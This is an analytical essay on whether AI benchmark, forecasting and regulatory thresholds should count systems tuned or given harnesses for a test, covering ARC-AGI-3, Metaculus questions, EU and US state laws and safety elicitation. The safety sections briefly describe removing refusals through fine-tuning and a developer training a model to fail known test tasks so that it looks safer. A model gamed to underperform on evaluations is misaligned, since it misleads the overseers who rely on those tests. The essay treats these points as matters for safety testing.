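Other companies have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may also come from that harness.

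Models with similar scores on the two older benchmarks can differ widely on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 96.5%, 83.9% and 72.44%, respectively. The difference on ARC-AGI-3 could reflect ability at unfamiliar games, the harness, or how much each company had its model practise. Readers can't determine which from the scores alone.

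### A harness is part of any useful system

People who use AI for work usually give the model a memory, some tools and a program that keeps it running, so a test without these may underrate what the system can do. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize has not verified this, and the team probably used the public games, since outsiders don't have the private ones. TNW reports that a harness from the chip maker Nvidia achieved a similar result with Opus 5.

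ARC Prize accepts that harnesses are valuable but objects to crediting a model with their designers' work. It expects the most general harness ideas to end up in commercial models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. Outside researchers first did this with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

This makes the boundary depend partly on who runs the software. ARC Prize tests whatever system a company provides through its interface, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the model might be using tools that outsiders cannot see. If an independent researcher adds a planning program to a model, the result belongs on the Community Leaderboard, but the same program counts as part of the model if the company runs it on its own servers and sells it to everyone. Selling it to everyone gives some assurance that the program is useful for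 more than one benchmark, but a company could still set up its system to use a puzzle-solving routine only when it detects a puzzle.

A better distinction is between harnesses that provide tools useful for almost any task, such as memory and a place to run code, and those that provide help for particular tasks, such as a list of strategies for grid games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program. But Astra came up with the strategies for that game itself, so the case against counting them is much weaker than for strategies a person wrote in advance.

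### Revenue as a stand-in for generality

The revenue condition is easier to check than a company's training data, but it favours large firms. A small laboratory could train a very general model and fail to qualify because few people had bought it yet, unless it open-sourced the whole system. ARC Prize reduces this bias by choosing models at its discretion, and its results include younger companies such as Inception and Reflection. It is also flexible about other conditions. The policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but every one of Astra's runs cost more than that.

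The revenue condition also does little to ensure that a model's ARC score wasn't raised by practice, although it makes it likely that the model is general. Customers can refuse to buy a model that is good only at puzzles, but they won't notice if a company adds a few million puzzles to the training of a model that is good at everything else. OpenAI was a large company with a broad range of customers when it trained o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1.

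### Training that ARC Prize cannot see

ARC Prize knows about the 300 puzzles because OpenAI told it. It has no right to inspect anyone's training data, and indirect signs, such as Gemini's use of the ARC-AGI colour code, can show that a model is familiar with the benchmark but not that its developer meant to prepare it for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* promises to discount targeted preparation only "to the extent possible". If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its evaluation sets, it can investigate, remove the scores and ban them permanently, with advice from a panel of three academics. But it needs grounds for suspicion first, and it would have few if a company trained on games it had invented itself.

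ARC Prize believes that leading models have been trained heavily on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it still publishes new scores on both, as high as 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. It built a benchmark in a different format instead of trying to establish which companies had trained their models this way.

Scores are hardest to attribute to benchmark-specific tuning when a test format is new, because existing models cannot have practised on it. The developers of every later model have seen the public examples and had time to imitate them. By the time three companies had passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize was already considering what the next benchmark should test, including open-ended invention.

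## Why do forecasting questions exclude tuned systems, and what does that cost?

ARC Prize can write a new benchmark once developers have had time to practise for the old one. But someone who writes a forecasting question has to choose the tests years in advance and keep to them, because other people make predictions based on the wording. The resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling the question, must therefore specify from the start which systems count.

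The best-known example is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the website Metaculus, where users forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had made forecasts.

### The Metaculus question, clause by clause

An early version of the question, on Metaculus, has the more ambitious title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires "a single unified software system" that satisfies four criteria a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

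| Test | What the system must do | Limit on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person | None stated |
| Pronouns | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | None stated |
| School maths | Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
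| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms | The equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. According to Metaculus, this requirement is meant to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" specialised for such tasks. A chatbot that sent the maths questions to one program and the game to another would not meet it.

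But the clause does not clearly exclude tuning. A developer could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The same weights would then handle all three tasks, and the model could also explain its answers. Judges might still reject it because the question also asks for a system "applicable to many problems", but they would have to decide how many problems that requires.

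The SAT limit allows training on other maths problems if they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams", so it restricts practice on the test task as well as contamination. It's less clear whether it allows training on imitations of SAT problems. If a developer generated 50,000 problems in the style of the SAT, one judge could call them distinct because no exam contained them, and another could say they were effectively SAT problems.

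The limit is also nearly impossible to check. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016, but it did not publish the training data, so outsiders could not count the exams in it. The College Board, which runs the SAT, puts full practice exams on its website, and a developer who trains on much of the web could easily exceed the limit unintentionally.

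The 100-hour limit comes closest to Chollet's idea of controlling for experience. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Researchers commonly let a system play an Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours. Go-Explore, a system from Uber's AI lab, beat expert human scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but it used billions of frames. The limit excludes such a system but allows one that learns about as fast as a person.

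However, it does not restrict what the system may have read. The game dates from 1984, and a model trained on the web has probably seen descriptions of its rooms and traps. It could start its 100 hours with knowledge that a new human player wouldn't have.

Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. In practice, enforcing the SAT limit would probably depend on the developer's word and whether the judges believe it.

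### Which wording applies?

The text that Our World in Data (2023) reproduced in March 2023 still included the SAT limit. A copy from December 2024 has the same SAT criterion without the limit. Metaculus may have removed it between those dates, or whoever made the later copy may have shortened the text. Nobody could verify the limit, which would have been a good reason to remove it, but there is no evidence that this was Metaculus's reason.

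The limit on SAT exams excludes a model trained on a thousand of them, however good it is at maths. Without that limit, the same model meets the criterion, and the question explicitly limits practice only for the video game.

The question was still open on 30 October 2025, with an estimate of 17 October 2027 and a closing date in 2200. A later list of questions on Metaculus still showed a live forecast, with a median of 3 September 2027 and a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The median alone doesn't show whether the estimate is that late because forecasters doubt that AI will have the abilities or because they doubt that anyone will demonstrate them under these conditions.

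### Other questions have other rules

Forecasters have no common rule about tuned systems. Some ask for a unified system, some exclude special preparation, and others accept any system that reaches the required score.

Metaculus also has a harder question about general AI. A copy on the prediction-market site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, again requires a single unified system, and its tests include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs tournaments, similarly asked in 2022 when the first "unified AI system" would meet a list of criteria. As with the older question, a tuned system can still count as unified.

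Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, has clearer exclusions in its forecasts for 2026. The author gave about an 80% chance that AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon, or a similarly hard game, without being fine-tuned for it and with only a generic harness. The author gave about a 20% chance that AI would match a top human player with 50 hours' practice at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. This second forecast also assumed that the model had not trained on guides to the game, which closes the gap in the *Montezuma's Revenge* clause.

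Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that these conditions exist because games are useful for measuring how well an agent can try things out and improve over several hours of play without help designed for that game.

By August 2026, the author judged that AI had met the Pokémon forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and Fable, a later Anthropic model, had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The card-game forecast remained unmet, and allowing task-specific harnesses would not have changed that. With a harness built for *Slay the Spire*, agents in one project won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher.

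At the other extreme, the Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* allows "any amount of scaffolding", meaning any harness. If there is no clear result, the author will estimate the chance that one engineer, given four months, could fine-tune a pre-2026 model and build a harness that beats the community. The market is about what someone could get out of existing AI, so excluding tuned systems would defeat its purpose.

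Another Metaculus question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), is about QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Its title specifies only a "non-human" score by January 2025, which on its face allows a model fine-tuned for the test. The community forecast was 80.6, but the result was 69.7. So accepting more kinds of systems does not guarantee that a milestone will arrive earlier than forecasters expect.

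A question can also use a date to limit preparation. In the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the AI had to be built before that olympiad. One trader argued that a gold-medal score by OpenAI's o3 on the 2024 exam would therefore not count. A date rule prevents training on the exam itself and is easier to check than a list of training data. But a developer can still spend a year training a model on older olympiad problems.

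| Question | Is a specially tuned system allowed? |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Limits SAT training in some copies; requires one system |
| Manifold, copy of the harder general-AI question | Requires one system, which does not itself exclude tuning |
| Planned Obsolescence, game forecasts | No |
| elifland, QuALITY | Yes, on the wording of the title |
| *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* | Yes, explicitly |
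| *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* | Limits when the system was built, which does not itself exclude tuning |

### What the exclusion protects

A forecasting question needs an event that strangers can agree has happened, but people usually care about that event as a sign of something harder to observe. Most readers of the Metaculus question want to know when AI will be able to do many kinds of intellectual work, not when software will explore 24 rooms in an old video game.

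Tuning can separate the event from the development it stands for. Suppose a question asks whether any AI will score 95% on the university's maths benchmark by 2030. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a general-purpose model will do it. If none does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will get the score with a system built for the benchmark. Her forecast should be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65

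or 65%. A reader who takes this as the chance that a general-purpose model will succeed will be wrong by more than a factor of two. The forecast also depends on matters that have little to do with general capability, such as whether a company offers prize money for the benchmark.

Excluding tuned systems would bring her forecast back to 30%. It would also make the outcome more informative. As in the earlier example with 1,000 systems, a pass is much better evidence of generality when nobody has tuned the narrow systems.

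But an exclusion can also keep a question open after a general-purpose model has the required abilities. For example, a model that could do every required task in 2028 would not count if its developer had trained it on eleven SAT exams. A trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* predicted that "nobody will bother to exclude those questions" to satisfy Metaculus. According to another trader, the market's author chose to rely on expert consensus instead. That avoids an unverifiable condition, but forecasters then have to predict what the experts will think.

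Clear criteria bias forecasting questions toward tasks that are easier for AI. Planned Obsolescence chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Excluding tuned systems doesn't remove this bias, because even an untuned model may be better at tasks with a definite score than at planning a wedding, where much of the difficulty is deciding what matters.

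### Drafting a clause

A workable clause has to settle several things that the word "general" leaves open. It should say whether the same weights must do every task, whether training on the official training split counts as tuning, and how to treat harnesses and training data that resembles the benchmark. It should also say who decides whether a system qualifies when its developer keeps the training data secret.

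The following clause is one way to do this, using the maths benchmark as an example:

> This question resolves on the first date when one AI system scores at least 95% on the university's private test set. The developer must offer the system to the public for general use, and the system must use the same weights for the test as for other tasks. Neither the developer nor the tester may have trained the system on the benchmark's training split, or on data they made or selected to imitate the benchmark. Ordinary maths training and accidental exposure to public examples are allowed, but exposure to the private test items is not. The harness may provide memory, summaries of earlier work and general tools such as a calculator, but not strategies that a person wrote for this benchmark. The developer must confirm in writing that it met these conditions. If it does not do so within 90 days, or if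 credible evidence contradicts its confirmation, three judges named before the question opens will decide by majority which account is more likely.

The clause allows accidental exposure to public examples because few models trained on the web could otherwise qualify. It bans training on the official training split, even though that is legitimate, because the question is about general capability, not cheating. A question about the best available maths software should drop that ban.

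The same conditions, applied to ARC-AGI, would exclude o3-preview, which OpenAI trained on about 300 public puzzles. They would allow the memory settings that OpenAI recommended for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a clause about purpose can't fully settle the case of a company that trains on huge numbers of puzzles and says it wants to improve reasoning in general. Judges would have to decide whether to believe the company, and forecasters would have to guess what the judges will decide.

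### Do tuned systems give early warning?

Excluding tuned systems has another drawback. If these systems show what general-purpose models will soon be able to do, a forecaster who ignores them would miss useful evidence. In some recent cases, general-purpose models later matched what tuned systems had done, though the delay varied a great deal.

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the o1 model further on programming with reinforcement learning and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the system generated 10,000 programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and ranked them. Contestants could submit up to 50 attempts per problem.

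With that limit, o1-ioi scored 213 points and placed at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, enough for a gold medal. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem and without the special procedure. OpenAI published this result in February 2025, about five months after the contest.

The special version had therefore shown that a gold-medal score was possible, but only under conditions that no contestant had. Codeforces results help separate the effect of the extra training from that of the hand-designed procedure. OpenAI estimated a rating of 1673 for o1, 1807 for o1-ioi without the full procedure, and 2214 with it, so the procedure contributed more than the training. OpenAI's estimate for o3 was 2724, so within months general progress had raised the rating by more than the two combined.

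The delay was longer in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

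AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, which met the gold-medal standard. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. A year later, according to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 and so solved even the hardest problem, which no model had done in 2025.

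Gemini also had some special preparation, so this was not simply a specialised system in 2024 followed by a general one in 2025. Google said that it had given the model a collection of high-quality solutions to maths problems and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. The judges would have had good reason to reject it under the clause above. Publicly available models did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 exam. So the gap between the first specially prepared system and a general-purpose model with no special help was probably longer than a year.

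Harnesses can also give early results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 using a harness that an independent programmer had built for the game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Red* a year later with much less help. The two models come from different companies, so the one-year gap is only a rough estimate of how long it took for the harness to become unnecessary.

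The delay seems shorter in forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Many specialised systems combine a general-purpose model with a forecasting harness, so better models can improve both groups. The gap may therefore persist even after general-purpose models reach the specialised systems' current level.

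### When the tuned system was hardly ahead

The 2025 ARC Prize competition is a counterexample. It ended in early November, and the winning team, NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. Later that month, ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 31.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since scored 83.9%.

NVARC's result gave at most a few weeks' warning of a similar score from a general-purpose model. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the scores come from different private sets and ARC Prize suspects that leading models have been trained on similar puzzles. NVARC's low cost was more impressive, at about $0.20 per puzzle compared with about $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro. A tuned system can show that a task needs less computation than people thought, even if another system did the task first.

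Other specialised systems succeeded far too early to be useful as warnings. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but anyone who then expected a general-purpose system to play that well within a few years would have been wrong by more than two decades. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved puzzles from intelligence tests, which general-purpose models could not do reliably until much later.

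Deep Blue combined chess-specific hardware with a search through possible moves, and little of that design would have helped with an unrelated task such as writing a letter. OpenAI, by contrast, built o1-ioi from a general-purpose model, and later models in the same line got better at competitive programming. A tuned version of a general-purpose model is therefore more likely to indicate what the next general-purpose model can do than a machine designed from scratch for one task.

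### Using fine-tuning to make predictions

The olympiad cases are easy to choose in hindsight because we already know that general-purpose models caught up. A better test is to make a prediction from tuned models before looking at the larger ones.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning to try to predict when models that could only guess at a task would start to improve with more training computation. Without fine-tuning, a small model's score is of little help, because models just short of that point and models far from it both score about the same as random guessing.

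Their method has four steps:

1. Take several small models that still perform at the level of chance with a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of data from the task.
3. Measure how the threshold for doing better than chance shifts as the amount of data grows.
4. Fit a curve to these results and extend it back to the case with almost no fine-tuning data, which gives a prediction for larger untuned models.

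Fine-tuning moved the threshold to less capable models, and fine-tuning on more data moved it further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same effect on MMLU and used it to correct a comparison, while Snell and colleagues used it to predict what future models could do. They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. In some cases, they could predict whether a capability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

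A factor of four is useful but not large. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing by four to five times a year, so at that pace the best predictions reached less than a year ahead. The study also used known tasks with training data, and the researchers could compare models from the same family. It helps much less with predicting when a new kind of system will handle a long project, for which nobody has thousands of solved examples.

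To make this kind of prediction, forecasters need several tuned models and a record of how much data each one received, which a single high score doesn't provide. If a company announces that its tuned system has passed an exam, forecasters still don't know whether a general-purpose model will pass it in five months or twenty years.

A platform could collect better evidence by opening two questions on the same benchmark at the same time, one open to any AI system and one that excludes tuned systems, using a clause like the one above. The time between their resolution dates would show how far ahead the tuned system was. Choosing the benchmarks in advance and keeping the failures in the record would prevent the platform from selecting only cases where general-purpose models caught up quickly.

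## Do legal and safety thresholds exclude tuned models too?

A forecasting platform can run separate questions for tuned and untuned systems, but a regulator or a company's safety team usually has to act on a single threshold. Which systems should count depends on the threshold's purpose. Thresholds for deciding whether a model is general tend to exclude narrow models. Thresholds for deciding whether a model is dangerous concern how much harm somebody could do with it if they worked at it, and in these tests the testers often tune the model themselves.

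### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality and is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ..." and that other developers can build into a variety of systems. The definition applies however the company sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Under *Recital 97*, in the Act's preamble, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics".

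The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The Commission decided it could not draw up a precise list, so it chose a rough test that companies can easily apply to their own models. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10²³ operations because that is typical for training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with a billion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would have reached it after about 95 billion tokens, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion.

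The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the rough test "not an absolute rule", and the Commission's examples show when it gives the wrong answer. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations passes the test, because it generates text and is well over the compute threshold, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does competently. The same goes for a model that only turns text into speech or only writes songs. A chess model with as much training fails the test, because it generates none of the listed kinds of output. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile for its size.

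The EU leaves out many narrow systems, but it doesn't exclude a general model because it was tuned for a benchmark. Under the guidelines, anything a company does to its model after the main pretraining run starts is part of the same model's development. If a company tuned its chat model on the university's 200 public maths problems, a forecaster might refuse to count the resulting score, but the company would still have the same duties for its general-purpose model.

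### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

If another company does the tuning, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Tuning for a benchmark will almost never use close to a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Further training of the same weights takes about the same compute per token, so another company would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Three passes over 50,000 lookalike maths problems of 300 tokens each come to 45 million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of those 5 trillion.

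If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model is in the Act's highest risk class, or a third of 10²³ otherwise. A company that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes, though its duties are heavier for models in the highest risk class. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now.

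The amount of computation is a poor guide to how much tuning changes a model. In the HANS experiment, 30,000 extra sentence pairs were enough to correct BERT's errors. A small amount of fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, which might increase the risk far more than lengthy training on legal documents. The guidelines allow such a modification to be treated as significant, because the one-third rule is only indicative. But the European Commission's FAQ presents the rule as the deciding condition, so a company that removes a model's safeguards with little computation will probably not become its provider.

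### Benchmarks in the EU's risk classification

The EU guidelines do not currently use benchmark scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but a footnote leaves open using them later.

Benchmarks have a larger role in identifying models with "systemic risk", the highest risk class. These are general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The EU AI Act provides for benchmarks to assess those capabilities, but it also presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. A company can contest this presumption with achieved or predicted benchmark results, which the European Commission considers alongside the amount of computation and other evidence.

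A company that contests its classification benefits from a low score, so it would have reason to test its model with a poor prompt and no tools. This is the opposite of the concern with leaderboards, where developers may prepare their models too well. The Commission strongly advises companies to submit information about training methods and expected tool use with their scores, which would make a deliberately weak test easier to notice.

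The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still appear to be current, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026 and includes no newer set on general-purpose models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the compute thresholds that year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority.

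### California and New York

California and New York have nearly identical definitions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same conditions and threshold.

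| Category | What makes a model general | Training computation | Role of benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Over 10²³, as an indication | None so far |
| EU, systemic risk | The model must already be general-purpose | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption | Companies can use them to contest the presumption |
| California, frontier model | Broad data, general design and adaptability | Over 10²⁶ | None |
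| New York, frontier model | Same as California | Over 10²⁶ | None |

Neither state excludes a foundation model because someone has tuned it. Tuning can bring a model under the law, because the total training computation includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, even if all the reinforcement learning was practice for a single benchmark. A chess program trained with ten times as much computation would stay outside the law because its developer designed it for one task.

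Legislators have practical reasons to prefer computation to benchmark scores. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. No benchmark score exists before training starts, and outsiders can't easily interpret a score without knowing how the developer prepared the model.

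Both states impose their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They use revenue to limit the burden on smaller companies, whereas ARC Prize uses it as a sign of generality.

Computation determines which models the state laws cover, but it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. To address that danger, both states require large developers to publish their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or specified crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

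Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model made a material contribution. ARC Prize has a similar concern about crediting a model with the work of its harness. But the states' lists of what a developer's safety framework must cover don't include how hard testers should try to bring out a dangerous capability.

### Testing with the attacker's methods

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with frontier AI safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It describes commitments in these policies to check whether models are approaching capability thresholds, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

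A chat model may refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Safety testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. They may try better prompts, add tools or fine-tune the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) directs testers to approximate what the relevant kind of attacker could get out of a model. They should use a version that rarely refuses, with the best harness available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers will be able to do the same.

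A 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, took a similar approach. Testers were to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, and to consider the gains a realistic attacker could get from harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories also commit to guarding against underestimating a model, and their testing effort should match that of realistic attackers.

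These policies do not require unlimited tuning. The right amount depends on who might misuse the model and what access they would have. If people can use a model only through a company's website, a clever prompt is a more likely threat than retraining. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can change them. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) lists GLM-4.6 as a leading model whose developer released all its weights without safeguards designed to resist tampering.

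### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI could not take back the weights of its gpt-oss models once it released them in August 2025, and it expected that some people might try to retrain the models to cause harm. Its researchers therefore tried such retraining themselves before the release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on security challenges in a programming environment. They then compared the tuned versions with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's o3, whose weights are private.

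The tuned versions did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but the researchers did not think it substantially advanced the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This kind of preparation would be a reason to reject a score on a general capability leaderboard, but it makes a reassuring result in a danger test more credible, because the researchers had tried to produce an alarming one. However, "worst case" means the worst that one team achieved with the methods of 2025. Somebody with better training data or newer methods might get further, and the weights are still available. OpenAI also had an interest in finding its models safe to release, though outside researchers can repeat the experiment,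 which they could not do with a closed model.

### The costs of being wrong

The two rules differ mainly because mistakes have different consequences. A forecaster who wrongly concludes that a system is general may lead people to expect too much of AI and plan badly, but if a safety team wrongly concludes that a model is safe, people may be hurt. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous can also do harm, by delaying a useful model or keeping it from doctors and security researchers, but a company can usually correct that mistake by testing again.

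Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and F the cost of treating a safe model as dangerous. Caution costs less on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, equivalently, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If both errors are equally costly, caution is worthwhile when p is above 50%. If missing a danger costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is worthwhile at anything above 1%.

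In the example with 1,000 systems, a system that passed but might have been tuned had only a 22% chance of being general. A forecaster who considers false positives and false negatives equally bad should not call it general. But a safety team that thought there was a 22% chance of catastrophic misuse would have good reason to act.

A single success after tuning can show that a dangerous use is possible, but showing that a system is general requires success at many different tasks.

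### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company's safety team tests its model, Cedar, on 100 private tasks that represent parts of a cyberattack, and treats a score of 60 or more as dangerous. Cedar scores 20 as released. The team then spends $5,000 fine-tuning it on other tasks of the same kind, and its score rises to 70.

A forecaster who wants to know whether general-purpose models can do such tasks without special preparation should use the score of 20. The safety team should use the 70 if Cedar's weights will be public, because a criminal could also spend $5,000. Both are right, because Cedar doesn't have the ability as released but can easily be given it.

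If the weights stay private and customers can't fine-tune the model, the score of 70 matters less, though it still shows what might happen if somebody stole the weights. The score would also matter less if the tuning had taken fifty experts and $50 million, because few attackers could repeat that and much of the skill might have come from the experts.

The safety team can find out how much Cedar itself contributes by giving an older public model the same tuning, as in tune-before-test. If the older model scores 68, attackers could already do nearly as well without Cedar, and the training data may be a greater danger than the new model. If it scores 25, releasing Cedar would greatly increase what attackers can do. The gpt-oss study compared models for a similar reason, though it did not give them all the same tuning.

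The team should also test a version of Cedar that it has trained only to stop refusing. If this version scores 65, Cedar already had most of the skill, and its score of 20 mainly reflected refusals. A forecaster interested in ability would then have to reconsider that score as well.

Both the forecaster and the safety team need test tasks that Cedar has never seen. If the team had tuned Cedar on the 100 test tasks, a high score might show only that it had memorised the answers, whereas an attacker would need it to handle new targets. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail those exact tasks, which would make it look safer than it is. Memorised answers could themselves be dangerous if they contained working attack instructions.

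## Is a model still general if it was trained on many benchmark-like tasks?

The forecaster who used Cedar's score of 20 assumed that nobody had specially prepared Cedar before its release. That assumption is risky for current models because developers train them by reinforcement learning on large collections of graded tasks, some of which closely resemble benchmark tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 kinds of task, 40 of which resemble well-known benchmarks. The model clearly wasn't tuned for one test, but its scores on those benchmarks reflect some preparation.

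### Where the tasks come from

Developers call a training task and its grader an environment. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 environments, including one in which the model sorts a list of numbers. A program generates the list, the model sorts it by reasoning without running code, and the program checks the answer. Once the model gets at least 90% of the hardest lists right, the program adds longer ones. Someone has to design the environment, but it can then supply any number of problems.

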